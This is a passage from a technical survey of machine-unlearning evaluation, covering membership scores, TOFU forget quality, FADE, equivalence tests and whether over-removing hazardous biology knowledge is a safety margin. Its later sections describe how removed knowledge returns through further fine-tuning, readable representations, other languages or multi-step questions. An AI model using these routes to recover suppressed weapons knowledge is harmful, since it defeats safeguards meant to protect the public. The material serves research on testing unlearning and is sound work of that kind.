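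The entry from ishumei-Chinchunmei scored zero, probably for the opposite reason. Its model still produced about 40 percent of what the organizers looked for in the forget set, so its AUC was more likely 1 than 0. The team's paper, *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), describes the membership score as showing how far knowledge is retained or forgotten, but a low score can't distinguish the two. ZJUKLAB needed to remove less and ishumei-Chinchunmei needed to remove more, which readers can't tell from scores of 0.048 and 0.000. Most teams scored close to zero on the larger model, so the published membership scores don't show how many of them removed too much.

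Evaluators can fix this by publishing the AUC itself or a signed score such as PrivLeak. But readers also need to know what each sign means, and the literature is inconsistent. *GUARD* (2025) and *DUSK* (2025) follow MUSE in treating positive values as over-removal. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the same formula for the same news benchmark but treats positive values as under-removal. Wei and colleagues also treat positive values as under-removal for the Enron emails, which is correct there because their AUC is defined in the opposite direction.

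The mistake can reverse the interpretation of a result. *Nullify* (2026) reports PrivLeak values on MUSE news of 108.91 for NPO, 108.12 for GradDiff and −100.00 for the task vector method, which it describes as "overcorrecting past the retrained reference". But in MUSE the original model scores −99.8, and the task vector method barely changed verbatim recall of the articles. A developer who believed the description would remove less, even though the model had barely forgotten anything.

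Printing the original model's score next to every signed score prevents this confusion. Under any sign convention, unlearning has removed too little if the new score is on the same side of the reference as the original model's, and too much if it is on the other side.

### When errors cancel out

Even a signed score can be zero when every example is wrong. Suppose three texts that the model never saw have losses of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.8, and four forgotten reports on the Challenger disaster have losses of 0.5, 0.7, 8.0 and 9.1. Two of the reports have lower losses than all the unseen texts, and two have higher losses. If each report is paired with each unseen text, the report has the lower loss in six of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is 0.5 and the membership score is a perfect 1. If the retrained model's AUC is also 0.5, PrivLeak is 0. Yet an attacker who looked for both unusually low and unusually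 high losses would identify all four reports.

This pattern is realistic because examples differ in how easily a model forgets them. *FaLW* (2026) studied image classifiers whose forget set contained many images of some classes and few of others. For each forgotten image, it compared the probability that the unlearned model assigned to the correct class with the probability that a retrained model assigned to it. Unlearning typically removed too little of the common classes and too much of the rare ones. An average over the whole forget set could therefore look right even when the results for both groups were wrong.

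The ZJUKLAB merger may be another case. Its AUC of 0.501 could mean that merging brought each biography close to the right level, or that some biographies stayed over-removed and others under-removed to the same degree. Xu and colleagues do not report the results for individual texts needed to tell which happened.

An evaluator can detect cancellation by comparing each example with its own reference before averaging. Suppose three forgotten reports have losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 2.7 in a retrained model and 0.5, 2.5 and 4.2 after unlearning. The differences are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Their average is zero, but the average of their absolute values is 1.0. The signed average shows whether unlearning removed too much or too little overall, and the absolute average shows how far the model is from the reference on a typical example. Reporting both takes little extra computation once a retrained model exists.

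Values vary from one retraining run to the next, so the evaluator also needs at least a second retrained model to measure how much difference is normal. U-LiRA compares each example with a group of models, which takes much more compute.

*Learning with Unlearning* shows how much the two kinds of score can disagree. After the deletion of individual CIFAR-100 images, the SalUn model classified 74.9 percent of the forget set correctly, close to the retrained model's 69.5 percent. The paper's own method, LwU, had a much larger gap, with 95.6 percent classified correctly. But when U-LiRA was used to distinguish each unlearned model from the retrained one image by image, its AUC was 0.89 for SalUn and only 0.55 for LwU.

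The paper concludes that accuracy on the forget set is a poor guide. The SalUn result supports this, because the model had a small average gap but clearly did not resemble a retrained one on individual images. The LwU result is less reassuring than it looks, because U-LiRA did worse than a crude rule that attributes every correct label to the unlearned model. That rule would reach an AUC of (1 + 0.956 − 0.695) / 2, or about 0.63. U-LiRA perhaps did worse because it had only 16 shadow models. A per-example test can reveal errors that an average hides, but a weak one can miss even an obvious gap in average accuracy.

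### When general damage looks like balance

Gradient ascent scored 5.2 on MUSE news, just outside the accepted range, although its model had lost all measured knowledge of the retain set. Lee and colleagues state that only one algorithm avoided severe privacy leakage, and from the table it appears to be gradient ascent.

A collapsed model can predict forgotten and unseen articles equally badly, which gives the same AUC as predicting them equally well.

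The exact figure for gradient ascent is uncertain, because the discussion in MUSE appears to count the method among those with an AUC above 0.7, which doesn't fit a PrivLeak of 5.2. But the same thing happened in the SemEval results, where gradient ascent had a membership score of 0.912, higher than any team's in the table, along with a task aggregate of zero and MMLU accuracy near chance.

*Nullify* therefore goes too far in treating a PrivLeak near zero as proof that a method removed as much as retraining would. Its own method, which steers activations without further training, scored −5.18 and reportedly kept the model useful. That is about as far from zero as gradient ascent's 5.2, so ranking by PrivLeak alone would place a working model and a ruined one about level. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 for another method, which edits the model in a single step. In its comparison too, gradient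 ascent left the model with none of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

Even the sign of the score can mislead when a model has collapsed. On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent scored −25.0, which Lee and colleagues label under-removal. Yet the model reproduced none of the text, answered none of the questions about it and had lost all measured knowledge of the retain set. The attack may have detected a remaining trace of training, or merely a difference between two sets of texts that the model predicted badly. Further unlearning would be the wrong response in either case. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) likewise warns that privacy scores are hard to interpret when models collapse, and finds that current methods do not protect privacy reliably from one training run to the next.

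DUSK addresses part of the problem by running the same attack on the retain set. An undamaged model should still predict retained texts better than unseen ones, because it trained on them. If unlearning makes the retained texts look unseen as well, a score called Retain Deviation rises. A high score would expose a model that reached a good PrivLeak by becoming equally bad at predicting all texts. It would not necessarily expose ZJUKLAB's model, which retained at least some of the retain set but could no longer give the location of the Eiffel Tower.

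Evaluators should therefore set separate minimums for retained knowledge and readable output, and compare two-sided scores only among models that meet both. The questions about retained knowledge must require written answers and include facts absent from the retain set. This check can be small, as Xu and colleagues needed only 50 questions to find damage that the three official scores did not show.

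## Comparing whole output distributions

An average gap or an AUC reduces each model to a few numbers, so errors on different examples can cancel out. Some researchers instead compare the distributions of the unlearned and retrained models' outputs over many questions, possible answers or training runs.

### TOFU's forget quality

The TOFU benchmark of invented authors comes with such a score, called forget quality. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues first calculate a truth ratio. One question asks which genre the author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the right answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 reworded the right answer and wrote five wrong ones in the same form, such as one that names romance. The truth ratio is

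average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded right answer)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens, so that long answers do not count as unlikely merely for being long. The rewording matters because a model gives an inflated probability to the exact sentence in its training data. Four models might produce these values:

| Model | Wrong answers, average | Right answer | Truth ratio |
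|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Retrained | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| Over-removed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Collapsed | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.9 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of all forget questions in the unlearned model with those in the retrained one. For each value x, the evaluator finds the share of each model's ratios that are at most x. The distance D is the largest difference between the two shares at any x. Suppose that half of the retrained model's ratios are at most 0.8. D is then at least 0.4 if 90 percent of the unlearned model's ratios are that low, which means too much knowledge remains, and also if only 10 percent are, which means the model has come to avoid the right answers.

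Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a D at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. It falls as D grows, so under-removal and over-removal both lower it, but it does not distinguish between them.

Maini and colleagues rejected tests that compare only means or medians, which would miss a model with half of its ratios too low and half too high. But D pools the questions, so it stays the same if two questions swap their ratios.

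The last row of the table shows another failure that this comparison can miss. A collapsed model can give right and wrong answers equally tiny probabilities, and so have the same truth ratio as a model that never learned the facts. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) report a probable case in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. They removed 5 percent of the authors in TOFU from Llama 3.1 8B and chose each method's settings mainly for forget quality. RMU's forget quality averaged 0.532, far above the usual pass mark of 0.05, while its utility score was 0.000.

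### The p-value depends on the number of questions

When the test compares two models on the same n questions, the standard approximation for large samples is

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

TOFU's three forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors, with 20 questions about each, so the same D leads to very different scores:

| Forget questions | p-value at D = 0.25 | Largest D that passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
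| 200 | 0.000007 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.00000000003 | 0.10 |

An unlearned model with a D of 0.25 passes easily on 40 questions and fails by a huge margin on 400. A more troubling example comes from Maini and colleagues, who compared Llama 2 7B trained on all the authors with a version trained without 20 of them and got a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. With 400 questions, that corresponds to a D of about 0.33. The same D on 40 questions would give a p-value of 0.026, so a model with nothing removed would fall just below the pass mark.

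Comparisons between forget sets are therefore unreliable. In Block and colleagues' results, NPO's forget quality was 0.793 for 5 percent of the authors and 0.185 for 10 percent. Doubling the number of questions while holding D constant would lower the score to roughly 0.3, so NPO's performance fell less than the two scores suggest.

A failure on the smallest set, by contrast, is strong evidence of a large difference. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested on Llama scored above 0.01 on it, which implies a D of more than 0.36.

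*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) reports D next to forget quality because "a p-value is not an effect size". This is an easy improvement, since the test already calculates D.

### Testing for equivalence

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, possibly because it used too few questions. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) nevertheless treats any p-value of at least 0.05 as a sign of "good forgetting". It justifies this threshold by the dataset's size of 4,000 instances, but in TOFU the test's sensitivity depends on the number of questions in the forget set, which ranges from 40 to 400. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) also interprets a higher p-value as "more complete forgetting".

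Nor is it enough that two confidence intervals overlap, as *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the models differ by at least a chosen margin until the data give strong evidence against it. The evaluator sets this margin in advance as the largest difference that would not matter. In the most common version, the models count as equivalent if a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The margin's lower limit guards against over-removal and its upper limit against under-removal.

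Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points either way, and an unlearned model answers 2 points fewer of the forget questions correctly than the retrained one:

| Standard error | 90 percent interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | −4.5 to 0.5 | no difference found | equivalent |
| 4.7 points (a tenth of the questions) | −9.7 to 5.7 | no difference found | not established |

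With an ordinary test, a developer can pass by asking fewer questions. With an equivalence test, asking fewer questions makes it harder to pass.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses this procedure with a margin of 5 points, slightly above the 3 to 4 points by which its results vary between training runs. The paper says that nobody seems to have used the procedure for such claims in unlearning before. It compares unlearning methods with each other, but an evaluator could set a margin for comparisons with a retrained model in the same way, from the differences between several retrained models.

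The same reasoning applies to D, but it requires a lot of data. By a standard 95 percent confidence bound, the true D could exceed the measured D by up to 0.15 with 400 questions and 0.47 with 40, so 40 questions cannot establish equivalence within any useful margin. These figures are too low, because the bound assumes that the questions are independent, and TOFU has 20 questions about each author.

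Some researchers consider equivalence with a retrained model the wrong goal. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods that use only gradients on the forget set cannot in general match a retrained model, because the right update depends on how the original training proceeded. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, argue that a test for any difference from a retrained model can reject a method that worked, because it cannot distinguish a failure to forget from harmless variation that the method introduced. They propose testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original.

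This relative test can miss over-removal. If the average loss on the forget set is 0.5 in the original model and 2.5 in the retrained one, a collapsed model with a loss of 100 is still closer to the retrained one. The test can show that a model has moved away from the original, but it also needs an upper limit on the distance from the retrained model.

### A better score for a model that still recites the answers

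Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found that forget quality can also miss obvious under-removal. They used gradient ascent to remove 1 percent of TOFU's authors from Llama 3.1 8B. The log of forget quality, which is zero for a perfect match, rose from −20.73 to −5.03. But when asked about an author it was supposed to forget, the model still repeated the original answers word for word, including the parents' occupations (florist and game developer).

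The score had improved because it is calculated from reworded answers. When Cho and colleagues used the original wording instead, it was −31.05. Gradient ascent had apparently changed the probabilities the model assigned to other phrasings without removing the memorized sentence.

This critique of the test is slightly unfair, because a model at −5.03 still fails. The pass mark of 0.05 has a natural log of −3.0 (−1.3 in base 10). The mistake is treating a rise in the p-value as a measure of progress. But the difference between −5.03 and −31.05 shows that the result depends on which sentences the evaluator scores. Testing both wordings would have caught this failure, although no fixed list can cover every way of phrasing an answer.

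### FADE: letting each model judge the other's answers

Cho and colleagues therefore propose FADE, which uses answers that the two models write themselves. It adds two terms for each question:

missing answers = average of log(P_retrained / P_unlearned) over answers written by the retrained model

unwanted answers = average of log(P_unlearned / P_retrained) over answers written by the unlearned model

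Each P is the probability that a model gives to the whole answer. Both terms are zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and neither term has an upper limit.

The missing-answers term detects over-removal, because it grows when the unlearned model can no longer produce guesses that the retrained model, which never saw the facts, would often make. The unwanted-answers term grows when the unlearned model produces text that the retrained model would hardly ever write. This text may be the deleted answer, which indicates under-removal, or gibberish or a refusal, which indicates over-removal.

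One TOFU question asks for the profession of an invented author's father. Suppose that the retrained model guesses "dermatologist" or "photographer" equally often and gives the deleted answer once in a million replies. Two faulty models would then score as follows:

| Unlearned model | Missing answers | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the deleted answer in 5 percent of replies, otherwise guesses normally | 0.05 | 0.49 |
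| Says "photographer" in only 0.1 percent of replies and "dermatologist" in the rest | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The leak in the first row barely affects the missing-answers term. Block and colleagues make the general point that an average over the retrained model's outputs is insensitive to anything that model rarely produces.

Cho and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question. For comparison, they also calculated FADE between retrained models that differed only in their random seeds. The table shows how unlikely each model found one natural guess about the father, "a dermatologist", and what it tended to write itself. A higher number means a less likely guess. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the old answer, and IHL is a replacement for gradient ascent:

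| Model | Negative log-probability of the guess | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Three retrained models | 3.0, 3.6, 7.4 | a plausible profession |
| DPO | 18.0 | a refusal, or "civil engineer" |
| NPO | 24.0 | rambling text about hairdressing or other jobs |
| IHL | 162 | "the the the the" |
| GradDiff | 1,408 | "and and and and" |
| Gradient ascent | 1,728 | "narratives narratives narratives" |

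No method brought FADE down to the level found between retrained models. FADE often levelled off far above that level with DPO and NPO, and it rose as training went on with gradient ascent and GradDiff. When Cho and colleagues used IHL to remove 10 percent of the authors, the model came close to the best possible forget quality and kept its utility, even though it produced replies like the one in the table.

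They found the same pattern in image generators. They trained Stable Diffusion on pictures in 50 artistic styles and then removed one style at a time. Some of the results were:

| Model | Monet images no longer recognized as Monet | FADE, Monet | FADE, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 | 108.2 |
| Second retrained model | 100% | 0.27 | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 209.4 |
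| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77% | 171.6 | 149.2 |

All four methods produced models that were further from the retrained model than the original was, for these two styles and for Picasso. When prompted for a Van Gogh, a retrained model consistently produces images in some other recognizable style. EDiff and ESD produce images with hardly any style, so an observer can guess what was removed.

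However, a model that is further from the retrained model is not always worse. FADE takes logs of probabilities, so a model that makes ordinary guesses extremely unlikely can score worse than one that recites a patient's records, even though the recitation is usually the greater privacy harm. It would help to publish the two terms separately and to check the sampled replies directly for deleted answers.

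FADE also covers only the questions the evaluator asks, so it can miss knowledge that another question would reveal. For images, it uses an approximation, because calculating the exact probability of a generated image requires too much computation.

### Measuring ε for each example

Forget quality and FADE usually compare one unlearned model with one retrained model. The formal definition of unlearning concerns the range of models that each procedure can produce, and the first NeurIPS unlearning competition tried to estimate ε from that range. Triantafillou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict age from photographs of faces. The forget set contained about 2 percent of the training images and included every image of each person in it. The evaluation had five steps:

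1. Run the submitted method 512 times with different random seeds, and train 512 models without the forget set.
2. For one forgotten photograph, record the probability that each of the 1,024 models gives to the correct age group, rescaled as in U-LiRA.
3. Try many rules for telling the unlearned models from the retrained ones by this value, with either one threshold or two.
4. Calculate ε for each rule from its error rates, and keep the largest.
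5. Repeat this for every forgotten photograph, award points that halve with each additional 0.5 in ε, and average them.

Let a be the share of retrained models that a rule misclassifies and b the share of unlearned ones. The estimate is the larger of

log((1 − δ − a) / b) and log((1 − δ − b) / a)

If δ is zero, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, these are 1.50 and 2.08, so ε is the larger, 2.08. Random guessing has error rates of 0.5 and gives an ε of zero. If a rule makes no errors, ε is infinite. With 512 models of each kind, the largest finite value of ε is about 6.2.

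Several leading entries beat established methods such as SCRUB and SalUn, both on forgetting and on the final score, which also counts accuracy. The comparison favours the entries somewhat because their developers optimised for this score, although Triantafillou and colleagues tuned the established methods on it too. An entry called Sebastian reset 99 percent of the weights in most layers and then retrained on the retain set. It had the best forgetting score but lost the most to the accuracy penalty.

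The per-example estimates also showed differences that were not visible in averages. Several methods with similar gaps in forget-set accuracy had very different forgetting scores, and some photographs had a high ε under every method.

This precision takes a lot of computation. The competition reduced the amount by starting all 512 runs of a method from the same original model. For their later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues ran the estimate 20 times, using 1,024 new models of each kind each time, which takes 20,480 original and 20,480 retrained models. Drawing repeatedly from a pool of 8,192 of each gave similar results. The competition's design, which used less computation, underestimated one entry, but the other ways of saving computation hardly changed the ranking.

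All this work goes into evaluating methods meant to avoid a single retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation requiring more computation than retraining "defeats the purpose" if it must be repeated for every deletion. Maini and colleagues had already ruled out the competition's approach for language models because it required too much computation.

### When nobody can afford a retrained model

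The compute needed to build a reference model depends on which data the developer wants to remove. Many companies train an open model further on private data, and deletion requests usually concern that private data. The developer can then build the reference by repeating only the additional training without the forget set, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

The reference has to match the original model in every other respect. *Unlearning at Scale* compared its models with a published TOFU reference from a different training setup, so it drew no conclusions about how well its method had changed the model's behaviour.

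An outsider who wants to verify a deletion may have no access to the private data. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called DCUE for this case. Its reference is the open model before the additional training, because that model never saw the forget set. GPT-4o mini picks out the key words in each answer, and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the open and unlearned models give to those words.

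Even a perfectly unlearned model will differ from the open one, because it has learned from the retained data. DCUE estimates this shift from similar questions that neither model has seen, and subtracts it:

corrected D = D on the forget set − D on unseen questions, but never below zero

The final score is the p-value of the corrected D. Miao and colleagues checked it against real retrained models, using 100 random sets of unseen questions. The score agreed closely with the true p-value in 199 of 200 trials on one model and in all 200 on another.

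But those trials covered only models that had unlearned nothing and models that had never seen the forget set. The subtraction goes wrong if unlearning damages the model in general, as these invented values show:

| Model | D on the forget set | D on unseen questions | Corrected D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Retrained | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Collapsed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

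A model that assigns almost no probability to any answer gets the same perfect score as the retrained model. DCUE can detect remaining knowledge, but over-removal therefore needs a separate test.

Its p-values can also make small changes look very large. In the largest test on Llama 2 7B, SimNPO raised the score by a factor of nearly 700 million, from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵¹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴², while the corrected D fell by only about 9 percent. Miao and colleagues rightly conclude that none of the methods came close to complete removal.

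A developer removing text from the original pretraining has no earlier model to use as a reference, but can still test the method on a model that takes little compute to retrain, then apply the same procedure to the large model. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* reports such a test on a simple model of material properties, with 200 deletion requests. Of all the methods compared, gradient ascent ended furthest from the retrained reference.

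Such a test spreads the work of evaluation over many later deletions, but only if the result carries over. Triantafillou and colleagues tried the competition's methods on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, which they had made similar in size and structure to the first. Some leading entries again beat the established methods, but they found no settings that worked well for another, Fanchuan, within the range they searched.

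## Whether over-removal is a safety margin for dangerous capabilities

Two-sided scores count any move past the reference as an error. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons might make that error on purpose, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Leftover ability to help build a weapon could cost many lives, while lost biology knowledge mostly costs researchers time.
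2. Nobody's privacy depends on hiding the removal of weapons knowledge, which a company can openly announce.
3. Stronger suppression leaves less dangerous knowledge in the model.
4. Suppressing past the reference costs little.

If all four conditions hold, the developer should push removal well past the reference. Uncertainty about the reference strengthens the case for doing so. Models trained on filtered data scored about 40 percent on the full WMDP biology test, where guessing gives 25 percent, and a developer who can't tell which figure is the right reference could aim for the lower one.

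The claim about privacy is sound for this kind of knowledge, and few people would dispute that a weapon could do far more harm than a gap in a model's knowledge of biology. The other two premises are much weaker.

### Whether stronger suppression leaves less behind

Stronger suppression does lower the score on the questions a developer uses to measure it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested how well that score predicts what remains. They removed hazardous biology from three open models with nine existing methods and one of their own, REX. They then gave every model that was still usable the same further training on general instructions, from which they had taken out the life-science material. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for Gemma 4, in percent:

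| Method | After removal | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| GradDiff | 28.6 | 77.4 |
| RMU | 29.2 | 60.8 |
| REX | 33.6 | 41.3 |
| SimNPO | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| NPO | 65.0 | 67.8 |

GradDiff had the lowest score after removal, but further training brought it back nearly to the original score. SimNPO scored 36 points higher than GradDiff after removal and 10 points lower after further training.

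REX adds new experts to Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. It trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in the new experts, deletes them, and uses a small amount of RMU to clean up the rest. Jin and colleagues got REX's 41.3 percent by doing the further training with the new experts attached and detaching them afterwards. The result shows that a developer can continue training a model before release without bringing back most of the knowledge, but it doesn't show how the released model would respond to someone else's training.

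*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests two reasons why unrelated training can restore knowledge. The removal may have moved the weights so little that almost any small change undoes it. Or the removed knowledge may share features with knowledge the model still uses, so that training on the latter rebuilds the former. In either case, a model can score very low on a test even though the removal was shallow.

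Image classifiers show the same mismatch. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, removed half the images of one CIFAR-10 class and counted how many passes of further training it took to bring the loss on those images back to about its original level:

| Model | Forgotten images misclassified | Passes to relearn them | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 9.5% | 17 | 93.3% |
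| Gradient ascent | 61.4% | 1 | 86.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 1 | 92.0% |
| RURK | 14.6% | more than 30 | 92.6% |

After gradient ascent, the classifier misclassified more than six times as many forgotten images as the retrained one did. Despite this severe over-removal, it relearned them in a single pass. NegGrad+ and RURK, Hsu and colleagues' own method, misclassified almost the same share of the images but were at opposite extremes in relearning speed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a similar combination in language models, where GradDiff pushed the target knowledge in the inner layers past the level of a random choice, but the models were still fragile under attack.

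Some evidence suggests that over-removal can provide a safety margin. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge was in each unlearned model before any attempt to restore it. Among models made with the same method, those with lower accessibility tended to recover less of the knowledge (the correlation was 0.45 or 0.71, depending on the version of the measure). Further suppression may therefore help when it also lowers accessibility, although the measure could not predict which facts would return.

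### Information that output tests cannot see

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, give a short proof that no test of outputs can settle the matter. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers h, its representation, and the last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get the scores for each class. Suppose there is a non-zero vector z for which Wz = 0. Then

W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh

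A model that adds z to the representation of every forgotten image gives the same outputs as one that doesn't, but anyone who can read the representations can tell the two models apart.

To see whether anything like this happens in practice, Yong and colleagues removed all airplanes from a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then froze the model except for its last layer and trained a new last layer on all ten classes. If this simple layer can pick out airplanes, the information must still be easy to read from the representation. Accuracy in percent was:

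| Model | Airplanes, model's own output | Airplanes, new last layer | Other classes, model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 45.1 | 98.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 97.9 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.4 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 54.2 | 27.6 |

The retrained model reaches 45.1 percent, probably because features learned from birds and trucks also fit airplanes to some extent, so only the excess over that figure counts as residue. SSD, Amnesiac and POUR-P exceed it by 25 to 38 points, yet they would pass any ordinary test because they recognize no airplanes and still recognize almost everything else. A safety margin can't help here because their accuracy on airplanes is already zero, so the developer has no lower score to aim for.

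After unlearning airplanes with UNSIR, the model had lost most of its ability to recognize the other nine classes but still kept more information about airplanes than a model trained without airplane images.

A readable trace doesn't always make recovery easy. When Yong and colleagues let the models relearn airplanes from very few examples, SSD relearned them sooner than any retrained model. Amnesiac failed to relearn them within the time allowed, even though airplanes had been easier to detect from it with the new last layer. The experiments also cover only the removal of whole classes from fairly small image classifiers. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) found a related problem at a larger scale. After 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were removed, every unlearned model's representations were closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's, even when its accuracy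 was close to the retrained model's.

### Forgetting in one language or script

A user can get around a removal without access to the weights if the same question works in another language. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tests this on a version of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, plus Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers accepted 93 to 99 percent of the translations they sampled.

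The main experiments use UNLEARN, which finds the directions in the weights that encode the facts and subtracts them. In English, it was the only one of seven methods to reach a forget quality above 0.1, the pass mark in this study, and it kept nearly all of the model's utility. Lizzo and Heck removed 20 invented authors from Llama 3 in one language and asked about them in others. The approximate values of D, the distance from the retrained model, follow from the p-values and the 400 questions:

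| Language of removal | Language of questions | Forget quality | D, before → after | Utility, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.257 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| English | Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.26 → 0.08 | 0.53 → 0.41 |
| English | Hindi, own script | 0.040 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.41 → 0.28 |
| Hindi, own script | Hindi, own script | 0.154 | 0.31 → 0.08 | 0.41 → 0.38 |
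| Hindi, own script | English | 0.002 | 0.29 → 0.13 | 0.62 → 0.43 |

After removal in English, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. It failed narrowly, since any D up to about 0.09 would have passed. The last row is more serious because the damage carried over from Hindi to English more easily than the forgetting did. Removal in Hindi closed only a little over half of the gap in English, yet the model lost almost a third of its utility in English.

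Lizzo and Heck take a failed test to mean that the information is still accessible. Forget quality can't confirm this, because it also falls when a model removes too much. Leftover knowledge is the likelier explanation, since D started high and fell only partway, but someone would have to read the answers to be sure. The tested facts are invented and were learned late in training, so hazardous knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

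*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), an earlier paper from the same project, suggests why broader removal does more harm. Facts seem to sit partly in a region of the weights that all the languages share and partly in regions specific to each language. Removing the specific part mainly affects one language, while removing the shared part causes forgetting in every language but also harms the model in all of them. Unlearning in several languages together is gentler, and it improved forgetting in every language the researchers had left out.

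Rephrasing a question can have a similar effect to translating it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions that need several steps of reasoning usually recovered more of the removed knowledge than direct questions did, across five methods including RMU and NPO. RMU's result on SUITE fits the same pattern. The model lost the shuttle's history but still revealed every fact about the disaster.

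Unlearning can therefore remove too much knowledge on the questions a developer tests and too little on others. Strengthening it on the tested questions worsens the over-removal and may not reduce the under-removal.

### What overshoot costs

The lost knowledge is concentrated in biology and health. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "concept bleeding" for damage that spreads from hazardous to harmless science because the two share vocabulary and lines of reasoning. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 percent of the MMLU questions but account for 57 to 75 percent of the points that the models lost in the results for REX. The average loss in these subjects was thus between 7 and 17 times the loss in all the others. Most of this damage does not show in an overall MMLU score, but doctors and biologists would notice it.

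Some of the work that researchers lose to over-removal would have saved lives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. It is therefore too simple to weigh lives against researchers' time.

Overshoot can also turn a model's answers on a whole field into gibberish and show outsiders which topics the developer considered most dangerous. A multiple-choice score far below chance reveals information about the right answers.

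Without some limit, the safety-margin argument would be a reason to use gradient ascent. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced all three models to chance on hazardous biology, a lower score than any usable method produced. It also reduced them to close to chance on MMLU and to zero on school mathematics.

### Two-sided does not mean symmetric

None of this makes the two kinds of error equally bad. A two-sided metric has to get worse in both directions, but it may get worse faster in one of them. The simplest such score is

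cost = a × residue + b × overshoot

where residue is how far the model falls short of the reference and overshoot is how far it goes past it. For dangerous capabilities, a should be much larger than b.

If the developer knew exactly how much suppression would match the reference, the best choice would be that amount, whatever the weights. A margin makes sense only because the developer doesn't know. Suppose the right amount lies somewhere between 80 and 120 units, with every value equally likely, and that a is 9 and b is 1:

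| Suppression applied | Average residue | Average overshoot | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| 110 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| 116 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| 120 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 160 | 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The best choice is 116, which is 16 units above the middle of the range. Each extra unit of suppression lowers the loss by 9 if some residue is left and raises it by 1 if none is, so the expected loss is lowest when the chance of any residue has dropped to b / (a + b), or 10 percent. With equal weights, the best choice would be 100. Increasing a moves the best choice closer to 120 but never beyond, because past that point there is no residue left to remove. At 160, the expected loss is higher than it would be with no margin.

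Now suppose that another 10 units of residue can be reached only in a language nobody tested, and suppression doesn't affect them. They add 90 to the total in every row, and the best choice is still 116. The high value of a is then a reason to look for that language, because more suppression won't reduce the largest part of the total.

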